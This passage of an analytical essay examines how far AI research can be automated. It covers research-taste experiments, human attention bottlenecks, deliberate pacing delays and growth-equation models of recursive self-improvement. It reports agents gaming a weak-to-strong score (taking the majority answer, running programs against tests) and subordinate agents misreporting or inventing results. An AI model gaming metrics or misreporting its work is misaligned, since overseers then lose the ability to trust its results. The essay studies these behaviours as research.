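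This is a good reason to think that neglect won't cause sudden jumps in the automation of research. It doesn't rule out a technical advance that makes many tasks automatable at once, because no amount of effort can exploit an advance before someone makes it. Paleka doesn't claim to know whether automation will stay smooth to the end, and thinks the answer depends on how much other bottlenecks slow it down.

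In Anthropic's index, the share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, but Claude's skill may have improved smoothly over that time. The share counts only work above a threshold, so it can jump when many tasks cross the threshold together. If Claude was almost good enough to lead a quarter of the tasks in February, a modest improvement would have let it lead that quarter by August. About two-thirds of the work is now one level below the threshold, and how soon it crosses depends on how close it is, which the index doesn't show.

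### Extending Anthropic's index to 2027

The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites this extrapolation as one of several methods that give about the same date.

Anthropic has published only two totals for work that Claude leads, and almost any curve would fit them. The next table treats the February figure as exactly 1 percent.

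| Curve through both points | Claude leads half the work | Claude leads nearly all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | February 2027 | February 2028 |
| S-shaped (logistic) | October 2026 | June 2027 |
| Exponential | September 2026 | November 2026 |

The exponential curve is almost certainly wrong, given that Anthropic's staff told METR this autumn that AI still sped up research mainly by assisting them. The other two curves are eight months apart, and the data can't distinguish between them.

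Even if Claude led all the work, the human share wouldn't be zero, because a person still supervises and approves work at that level. If supervision took a tenth of the time people used to spend on the same tasks, research could go at most ten times as fast under Amdahl's law. Full automation would require reaching the next level, where Anthropic has recorded no work, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

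The work will also change by 2027, which is why a commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work that AI does a nearly useless measure. Companies might also choose to slow down, and Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate on the pace of progress.

METR looked for obstacles in algorithms, data and compute that might stop the trend, and found no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

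Models with more cautious assumptions give much later dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) has eight parameters, where the AI Futures Project's model has 33. It also leaves out the full automation of coding and AI with better research judgement than any person, both of which speed up progress in the AI Futures Project's model. Its median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI R&D is late 2032, five years after Todd's, even though it assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving at their current rates. It predates METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so an updated estimate might be earlier.

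Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, falls between the two. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he gives a 30 percent chance that by 2027 an AI system will be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involved, and about 60 percent by the end of 2028. Clark bases this mostly on benchmark trends, so his estimate has some of the same weaknesses as the time horizon, including reliance on tasks that are easy to grade.

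## Which research work may stay human, and why

Trends on easy-to-grade tasks are weak evidence about research that no program can grade, such as deciding what to work on for the next month. People may stay necessary because they choose better questions, because they can judge results that have no score, or because someone has to direct AI agents and check their work. These reasons would disappear if AI became better than people at everything, though a company could still choose to keep people in the process even if it didn't need them.

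### Research taste

*Research taste* is skill in choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort. It may be hard to automate because there is no obvious way to score it. An agent can make a program faster by trying changes and keeping those that help, but it can't as easily use trial and error to learn what evidence would settle a question, or when to give up on an approach and start again.

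In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these skills with "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of a strong paper that wasn't public yet, then asked one of its authors to grade the agent's answer like a submission to a leading conference. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the grader had spent months on the same question.

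One question was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and further credits for experiments.

The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, though the agents had handled the engineering well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and they needed people only for logistics, such as a bug in the agent software. Nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also good, and both graders saw their own early ideas in them.

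The agents went wrong when their early tests failed. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, on little evidence. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, a conclusion its grader called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

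Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders also co-authored the evaluation, and some members of its core team openly consider runaway self-improvement unlikely in the near future. But the scores were so low that bias probably explains little of the result. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same way, except that this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

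It is harder to tell how long the result will hold. The agents wrote much worse papers in pilot runs without extended reasoning, so more reasoning was already improving their research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger models.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a related experiment, in which agents also chose what to study. Two AI models reviewed the five resulting papers and gave average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they rated the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design. This is what one would expect from careful researchers with poor taste, but it is weaker evidence than the shadow evaluations because AI did the grading.

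### An experiment where agents beat people

An experiment at Anthropic seems to point the other way. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how agents worked on "weak-to-strong supervision", where a strong model has to learn from the answers of a much weaker one. The problem resembles that of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Its score is the share of a performance gap that a method closes:

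gap closed = (strong model's result − weak teacher's result) / (best possible result − weak teacher's result)

If the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right and the strong model could at best get 80 percent, a method that brings the strong model to 70 percent closes half the gap. Two researchers spent seven days on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and closed 97 percent, for about $18,000.

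The comparison favored the agents. The researchers tuned four methods from earlier work, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also put in 800 hours, whereas two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112.

Even so, the result counts against human taste. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, their technical report on the experiment, that the agents succeeded in many directions the team had expected to fail. If the team had allowed only the ideas it believed in, the agents would have missed some of the methods that worked.

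Not all the methods worked elsewhere. The best one closed 94 percent of the gap on mathematics questions and 47 percent on coding, while the second-best made coding results worse. When Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic thinks the trial may have been too limited, since it tested one idea and used a simple way of scoring.

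People also did a small but important part of the work. They picked a problem with one objective score and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague hint about where to start. Without the hints, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still closed nearly three times as much of the gap as the two researchers. The agents also did worse when people prescribed a fixed sequence of steps.

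### Why both results can be true

The two experiments differ most in what an agent learned when an idea failed. In Anthropic's experiment, the agent got a low score and could try something else, and each training run took less than two hours. Agents in the shadow evaluations got a disappointing result from a small dataset and had to judge whether the idea was wrong or the test was too weak, and they tended to give up on the idea. A reliable score removes much of the need for that judgement.

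Many cheap attempts can also make up for poor taste, as Anthropic suggests. Suppose that one in 50 of an agent's ideas works, compared with one in five of an experienced researcher's. If a test costs $200, the agent spends $10,000 on average to find an idea that works and the researcher spends $1,000. A company might pay the extra $9,000 to save the researcher's time. If a test costs $1 million, the averages are $50 million and $5 million, so the researcher's judgement saves $45 million. Human taste should therefore matter longest for large experiments, including those that test whether an idea still works in a much bigger model.

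Researchers disagree about how much AI research would gain from better taste. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined that AI had replaced every employee with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. One thought that many people already choose experiments very well, and that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, in which case choosing better could help a lot. A third expected a substantial speed-up once AI matched people at setting priorities and planning research.

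If noise puts a low limit on how good research taste can get, AI can't gain much from superhuman taste. But AI would also have less to learn before it matches the best people, so humans might stop being the bottleneck sooner.

Even with 900 times the labour and no people left in the research, the five interviewees expected progress to be only about 2 to 20 times as fast, mainly because experiments need compute. Forethought interviewed them in March 2024, before agents could run experiments by themselves, and found them through its authors' professional networks. Their estimates are informed guesses, but they show that people who expected fast progress didn't think human labour was the only thing holding research back.

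### Judging results that no test can grade

Somebody also has to decide whether a result is real and whether it matters. In Anthropic's experiment, the score was supposed to judge this, but the agents found ways to score well without doing the intended task. On the mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a coding task, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program against some tests and used the results as its answer. Anthropic caught this and disqualified the entries.

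Wen and colleagues found that limiting how many times agents could submit answers helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. They expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from generating and testing ideas to designing metrics that agents can optimize without exploiting flaws. The data-filter project described earlier would face the same problem. An agent that tries 500 filters against one mathematics test will probably find a few that merely keep text resembling the test. Someone has to catch these false successes, and there will be more of them as agents run more experiments.

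AI might learn to catch flaws in research. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers raised many of the flaws that the human graders considered most serious, including hand-picked examples and a measure that might be circular. But they listed these flaws among many minor complaints, and the agents gave every complaint similar weight. The agents' own reviewers were also too generous, mostly returning a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

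If AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use their verdicts as a score to train agents to do better research. As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, their experiment can't show whether reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. An easy way to find out more would be to give the same reviewers the human authors' papers without saying who wrote them.

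Anthropic hopes that developers could eventually use weak-to-strong supervision to train models to evaluate vague tasks, such as deciding the scope of a research project. This depends on whether a model can learn good judgement from an imperfect teacher. The idea remains unproven because the attempt to improve Sonnet 4 failed.

Takeoff speed depends on how much of AI development requires this sort of judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it depends on open-ended research and how much on improving results on existing measures. A better training method often improves a model's loss or benchmark scores, and Anthropic considers capabilities research less vague than alignment research. If Anthropic is right, the human share could shrink faster in capabilities research than in alignment research. People could then remain indispensable to alignment research during a hard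 takeoff.

### Directing and checking the agents

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied how the company's workforce changed as agents took on more of the work. By August 2026, agents directed by individual employees worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisations, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. By a simple count of hours, people would do 5 percent of the work there.

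Yet the agents spent about 80 percent of these sessions waiting for a person to answer a question, approve something or give the next instruction. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the 80 percent as a share of delays, which would be a weaker finding because the delays might be short. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* and Financial Express describe it as a share of session time. If the 19 hours include waiting, research agents were active for only about 3.8 hours per human hour, which is close to OpenAI's ratio of 3.1.

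Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. At 250 words a minute, an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours a week to read everything their agents produce, more than ten times a 40-hour work week. Agents are also bad at showing which requests are urgent. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, quotes an engineer from the study who compares them to children who want a juice box opened as urgently as they want help with a bleeding finger.

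If an agent spends 80 percent of a session waiting for a person, immediate answers would let it do five times as much in that session, but one person can't answer every agent immediately. Suppose an engineer runs ten agents, and each works for 10 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. Attending to all ten takes 50 minutes, so in that time each agent works for 10 minutes and waits for 40. If the engineer starts ten more agents, all twenty wait 90 percent of the time, and no more work gets done. If a better model can work for 20 minutes before it needs the same 5 minutes of attention, the original ten agents get twice as much done.

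The share of time spent waiting therefore depends partly on how many agents people choose to start. Extra agents may be worth starting even if they mostly wait, because a waiting agent uses little compute. Hochstein, a software engineer, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The amount of finished work the company gets per hour of human attention would be a better measure of the bottleneck.

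Employees have responded by doing more of what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as writing specifications for groups of agents, monitoring them, and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Meta-work rose from 10 percent of employees' sessions with Claude in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026, and its share is highest among infrastructure staff, at 29 percent. People also talk to one another more, and the median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier. Hochstein isn't surprised, because research since the 1980s has found that automation changes what people do, often giving them work that didn't exist before.

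### Is the attention bottleneck temporary?

So far, the limit on how many agents one person can direct has evidently risen quickly. In March 2026, Anthropic's agents, including those that run without an employee directing them, together worked more hours than people for the first time. Five months later, the employee-directed agents alone worked six times as many hours as people.

People are also giving each piece of work less attention. Between December 2025 and May 2026, code changes per engineer rose about 5.1-fold. Engineers' working hours can't have risen nearly that much, so the average change must have received roughly a fifth as much human time as before. Wilmers and colleagues compared AI-written with human-written code and found no significant difference in how often engineers later deleted it, removed it because of bugs, or reverted it. These measures would catch broken code but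 miss working code that nobody needed.

Some of the checking is moving to AI as well. Anthropic's employees have built an agent that sorts requests from other agents, and they have some agents review others' output. In the shadow evaluations, subordinate agents misreported or invented results five times, and the agent in charge, which had instructions to double-check them, caught the error each time. (If it had missed others, Kirgis and colleagues would have had to find those in the logs themselves.)

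Judgement looks likely to stay human longer than reading. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that when Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they could fully hand over at most 20 percent of their tasks, mainly tedious ones. Since then, the share of junior people among the company's technical hires has fallen from 27 to 9 percent. Managers now look more for judgement and independence, and less for specialist expertise. Hochstein interprets this to mean that agents can replace juniors on well-defined tasks, but that companies can't yet use them in place of a senior engineer's judgement. This fits the Baumol effect, in which the remaining human work becomes more valuable.

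Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who co-wrote the study, told Axios in January 2026 that Claude can put together an overview of research in minutes, but that its value depends on the user's ability to evaluate it (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026). He added that Claude struggled most with the most complex tasks people gave it. Several generations of models have come out since, so his remark is better evidence of which tasks AI does worst than of how badly it does them now.

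Hochstein also worries that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. That could make judgement scarcer in a ten-year takeoff, but in a takeoff of a year or two, the people who are already senior would still be working.

On this evidence, the need for people to read agents' output seems likely to end, but people could be needed for considerably longer to decide what is worth doing. Experts don't agree on how much longer. Toner and colleagues report that participants in the July 2025 workshop disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off as automation increased. Some people see AI's use in research as a step towards full automation, and others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

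Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the dispute, because the two sides make different assumptions about how research works. For example, both sides can accept all of Anthropic's figures and interpret them differently. Someone who thinks of research as a fixed set of tasks can expect better models to shorten the queue of waiting agents, while someone who expects each automated task to create new human work can point to the rise in meta-work.

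Tracking the human time spent on each successful research project, including meta-work and meetings, over several generations of models might show which of the two views is right. If that time keeps falling towards zero, the bottleneck is temporary. If it levels off while models keep improving, people will probably keep doing some of the work. Companies would have to compare projects of similar value, which is difficult when agents make small projects almost effortless.

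### Keeping people in the process by choice

A company can limit AI's part in research even when AI could do more. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. People and older models continue the research during the wait.

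How much a fixed wait slows research depends on how fast the research is going. In an extreme case, work on the next model couldn't begin until the newest one was allowed to help.

| Time needed to develop the next model | Time including the 14-day wait | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 6½ months | 1.08 times |
| 1 month | about 6 weeks | 1.5 times |
| 1 week | 3 weeks | 3 times |
| 1 day | 15 days | 15 times |

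At today's pace, the wait would hardly matter. In a very hard takeoff, it would be a severe limit, because a company could develop at most 26 generations of models a year. Older models could do much of the work in the meantime, so the slowdown would be smaller than that limit suggests. Improvements that don't involve a new model, such as better tools for agents, might also avoid the wait.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. This is probably partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so the later training run can use what researchers learn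 in the meantime. Other companies can also keep working. The estimate doesn't cover the 14-day wait, which applies to every new model and could add up to a longer delay.

Companies can also restrict what outsiders do with a model. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. This may keep some research outside Anthropic in human hands. It also means that independent tests of which research still needs people may use weaker AI than Anthropic's own researchers have.

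Limits like these last only as long as companies keep choosing them. A 14-day wait slows a company little while each model takes months to develop, but it would slow the company far more if AI could develop the next one in a week. The company would then have the strongest reason to drop the wait, especially if its competitors had never adopted one.

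## When AI research done by AI keeps accelerating

AI could eventually develop a new model in a week instead of months if each improvement sped up research by more than enough to offset the next one being harder to find. Otherwise, the acceleration from automation would fade, even if AI did all the research.

### The growth equation

Most models of this loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

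growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means software efficiency. When A doubles, the same chips get twice as much done. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5. Greenblatt's value of 0.7, mentioned earlier, is an estimate of λ. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will make duplication worse, because adding agents and compute to a problem also adds "loss and repetition".

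The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as the software improves. For example, a laboratory can remove duplicated text from its training data only once, and must then find other improvements. If β is 1, each doubling of the software's efficiency halves the percentage rate at which the same researchers can improve it.

With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, a laboratory would need four times as many researchers after each doubling just to keep up its pace. A company that relies on people can't hire that fast for long. But if AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes AI labour as compute, C, times efficiency. Putting C × A in place of R gives

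growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With chips held fixed, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. When research effort grows steadily, r also equals the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

Ord points out that this equation describes an explosion of labour, because a higher A only makes AI cheaper to run. AI could also become more intelligent, so he considers the model something of a lower bound.

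### One loop that fades and one that runs away

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, λ is 1, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If r is 0.7, the next doubling takes 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7, times as much work. There are only twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes 1.35 times as long, or about eight months. If r is 1.3, the next doubling takes only 1.7 times as much work, and twice as many researchers finish it in 85 percent of the time, or about five months.

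| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 8.1 months | 6 months | 5.1 months |
| Fifth | 20 months | 6 months | 3.2 months |
| Tenth | 87 months | 6 months | 1.4 months |
| All ten (about 1,000-fold) | 27 years | 5 years | 2.7 years |

According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Davidson's 2023 report called the outcome a "software fizzle" when r is below 1 and a "software singularity" when r is above 1. In the right-hand column, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 3.4 years. In practice, r would fall as researchers used up the remaining improvements, and the loop would eventually fade.

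Duplicated effort weakens both effects. With r still at 1.3 but λ at 0.5, the ten doublings take 3.6 years instead of 2.7.

The starting speed can matter as much as r. If full automation made research ten times as fast at the start, the fading loop, where r is below 1, would also complete ten doublings in 2.7 years, and the first five would take only six months. An r below 1 therefore doesn't rule out a hard takeoff. An r slightly above 1 doesn't guarantee one either, because at 1.07 each doubling takes only about 4 percent less time than the last.

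Ord shows that growth can also speed up forever without becoming infinite at any date. If successive doublings took roughly 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months, and so on, the first ten would take about a year and a half, but infinitely many would take forever. Growth can become infinite on a definite date only if the time taken to go once around the loop, which Ord calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero. If every new model needs a three-month training run, a laboratory can produce at most four generations a year. Each generation could still improve on the last by a larger factor than the one before, so a fixed generation time doesn't rule out a hard takeoff.

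### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that AI can already do all AI research and ask whether r is above 1. They expect research to get much faster as soon as such AI exists, because the available chips could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. If r is above 1, research would then keep accelerating.

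Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, not counting improvements that developers make after the main training. The cost of running models of equal quality halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson choose a figure between these two and assume that training efficiency and running efficiency both double about every six months.

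Progress elsewhere has varied widely. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition and every 25 days for the video game Dota, though the Dota data cover a short period. Among algorithms in general, nearly half of the types studied barely improved on large datasets over several decades. If AI came to depend on a very different kind of algorithm, that kind might also improve slowly, which could slow the loop.

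The answer also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli reports that staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. If efficiency doubles every six months, this gives an r of 1.6. Counting experiment compute as a research input lowers r to 1.2. But research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew only about 23 percent a year, and using that figure would raise r to nearly 7. Staff growth at the leading laboratories seems the better measure for language models, although these laboratories also use ideas from outside.

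Tadepalli also collects estimates by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Based on | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
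| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Eth and Davidson think new abilities may have contributed more to software progress than efficiency has, which would make estimates based on efficiency too low. But laboratories were also adding chips for experiments while they made these gains, and the loop would have to continue without more chips.

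Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* cites Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because β can be positive and still smaller than λ.

### How fast the human share must shrink

Eth and Davidson's question arises only after full automation, whereas Tadepalli asks what happens if AI research always needs people. He also objects to the standard equation because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI could do anything a strong one can. Tadepalli therefore separates AI's *efficiency*, the amount of research a chip can do on automated tasks, from its *capability*, the share of tasks that AI can do.

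Suppose a 1 percent rise in technology, A, increases the AI labour from a fixed stock of chips by η percent and shrinks the human-only share by μ percent. AI labour then grows in proportion to A^η, while the human-only share shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). Two limits apply to research effort:

- It can't exceed the total supply of labour, which in the long run grows like A^η.
- It can't exceed the human-bottleneck ceiling described earlier, which is proportional to (human-only share)^(−1/(1 − σ)) and so grows like A^(μ/(1 − σ)).

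The limit that grows more slowly eventually determines how fast research effort can grow. For progress to keep accelerating, that growth, reduced by duplication, has to outpace the rising difficulty of ideas. This gives two conditions:

efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

In this model, the human-only share can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, so the ceiling can rise without limit. Progress keeps accelerating if both the human-only share and the cost of AI labour fall fast enough.

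If λ and β are both 1, research keeps accelerating only if AI labour more than doubles each time technology doubles. Under Amdahl's law, where σ is 0, the human-only share must also more than halve with each doubling. If σ is 0.61, the share needs to fall by only 24 percent.

Suppose AI labour triples with each doubling of technology, but the share of research that only humans can do falls by just a fifth. Under Amdahl's law, the ceiling on research effort then rises by 25% per doubling, while ideas get twice as hard to find. Once that ceiling limits research, progress slows by more than a third per doubling, however many AI researchers are available.

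Research also slows if AI takes over tasks quickly but doesn't get cheaper to run. Automating more tasks then soon stops helping, and new ideas keep getting harder to find while the combined workforce of people and AI stays the same size. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AIs that do research.

### What the data imply

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of AI's efficiency by that of research staff. He assumes that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a ratio of 1.07. At that ratio, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling required for AI research done by AI to keep accelerating.

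He estimates capability returns from how fast the human-only share shrinks, which he infers from the growth of time horizons. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to additional compute. This gives capability returns of 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

Capability returns stay high enough for AI research to keep accelerating under either of two pessimistic assumptions, but not under both. They fall to about 1.35 under Amdahl's law, to about 1.4 if very long tasks are as common as in Tadepalli's lowest estimate, and to about 0.5 if both assumptions hold.

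Efficiency returns depend heavily on how fast AI is getting more efficient. Half of Tadepalli's estimate comes from the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed level of performance, adjusted for cheaper hardware. That source alone would put efficiency returns at 1.36. The other half comes from studies of training, one of which found that nearly all the gains from 2012 to 2023 depended on using more compute. Gains that didn't depend on scale came to only 2.6-fold over that period. If only those gains counted, efficiency returns would be about 0.1.

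Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of the simulations. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

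The 49 percent is the share of input combinations that meet both conditions when Tadepalli chooses inputs to span the published evidence, and a different choice would change it. He stresses that it is not the probability that an explosion will happen. The data come from years when people did nearly all the research. The simulations also take the model as given, including its assumption that η, μ and β stay constant forever.

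The model includes the inference compute used to run AI researchers, but not the chips they need for experiments and for training new models, so it can't show whether a shortage of either would stop the loop. Many of the simulated "explosions" would also be mild. With efficiency returns at 1.07 and λ at 1, if the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about four years, compared with five at a constant pace.

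In another economic model, described in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth becomes explosive once only 13 percent of tasks are automated. The model sets σ to 1, so the remaining human tasks never hold back growth. Its creators consider such bottlenecks important, but find that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them. Tadepalli finds the same for research.

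### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the loop as it operates today, with people still in it. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human labour or compute. Three quantities, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

- the returns to research, as in the estimates of r
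- how much a more capable model increases research effort
- how much better algorithms raise a model's capability

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. This is close to Tadepalli's 1.07, but the agreement is weak evidence because the two estimates share some sources. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For research to keep accelerating, those points would have to double research effort in turn, or raise it by roughly 15 percent per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

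The actual figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up programmers at all. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If all of the productivity gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, and the loop would need to be 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

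Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They also note that research effort usually rises by less than researchers' productivity, because researchers are only one input to that effort. The next table repeats the calculation for other estimates given earlier. Its last column uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 to allow for the compute that experiments need.

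| Gain in researchers' productivity | Strengthening needed if research effort rises equally | Strengthening needed with an exponent of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff, April) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2.5 times (Kwa's estimate) | 2.7 times | 4.9 times |
| 2 times (METR's survey, high) | 3.6 times | 6.5 times |
| 1.4 times (METR's survey, low) | 7.3 times | 13 times |

These are averages over a period when AI went from nearly useless to very useful in research, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. The polls at Anthropic don't clearly show this. Staff reported a fourfold gain in April and a twelvefold gain in October. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, Anthropic's version of the index would have risen about 14 or 15 points while the reported gain tripled, which works out to about 8 percent per point. But METR considers the October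 poll very weak evidence, so it can't settle the question.

In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the paper's calibration "very loose". They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

An acceleration could also end because AI helps with only some algorithms. If a chip program already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They also think AI might rapidly improve algorithms that are easy to test but progress more slowly on taste or on learning in unfamiliar settings. Research on testable algorithms could then accelerate by itself before AI improved as quickly at everything else.

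### Would the loop have to be five to ten times stronger?

The writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he calls this figure tentative. He expects AI to improve quickly and eventually to do research autonomously, but doubts that this would cause an intelligence explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough.

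A formula from Cunningham and colleagues gives the same range under plausible assumptions. They estimate that making AI researchers one index point better is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more of them. If running AI researchers takes up a tenth of research spending, as in the imaginary laboratory described earlier, one more point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. The loop needs each point to add 15 percent, so it is 5 to 10 times too weak.

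Companies don't publish the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, but it is probably rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If running AI researchers took up half of research spending, the loop would be five times as strong as in the earlier example. It could then just about sustain itself at the favourable end of the estimate. At the unfavourable end, it would fall slightly short even if all research spending went to running AI researchers.

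Naam's figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the loop's strength in 2026, though at the pessimistic end. It doesn't show that the loop will stay that weak as the human share shrinks. Tadepalli's conditions concern the long run, when AI does almost all the work, so his efficiency returns of about 1 can be right even if today's loop is several times too weak to keep accelerating.

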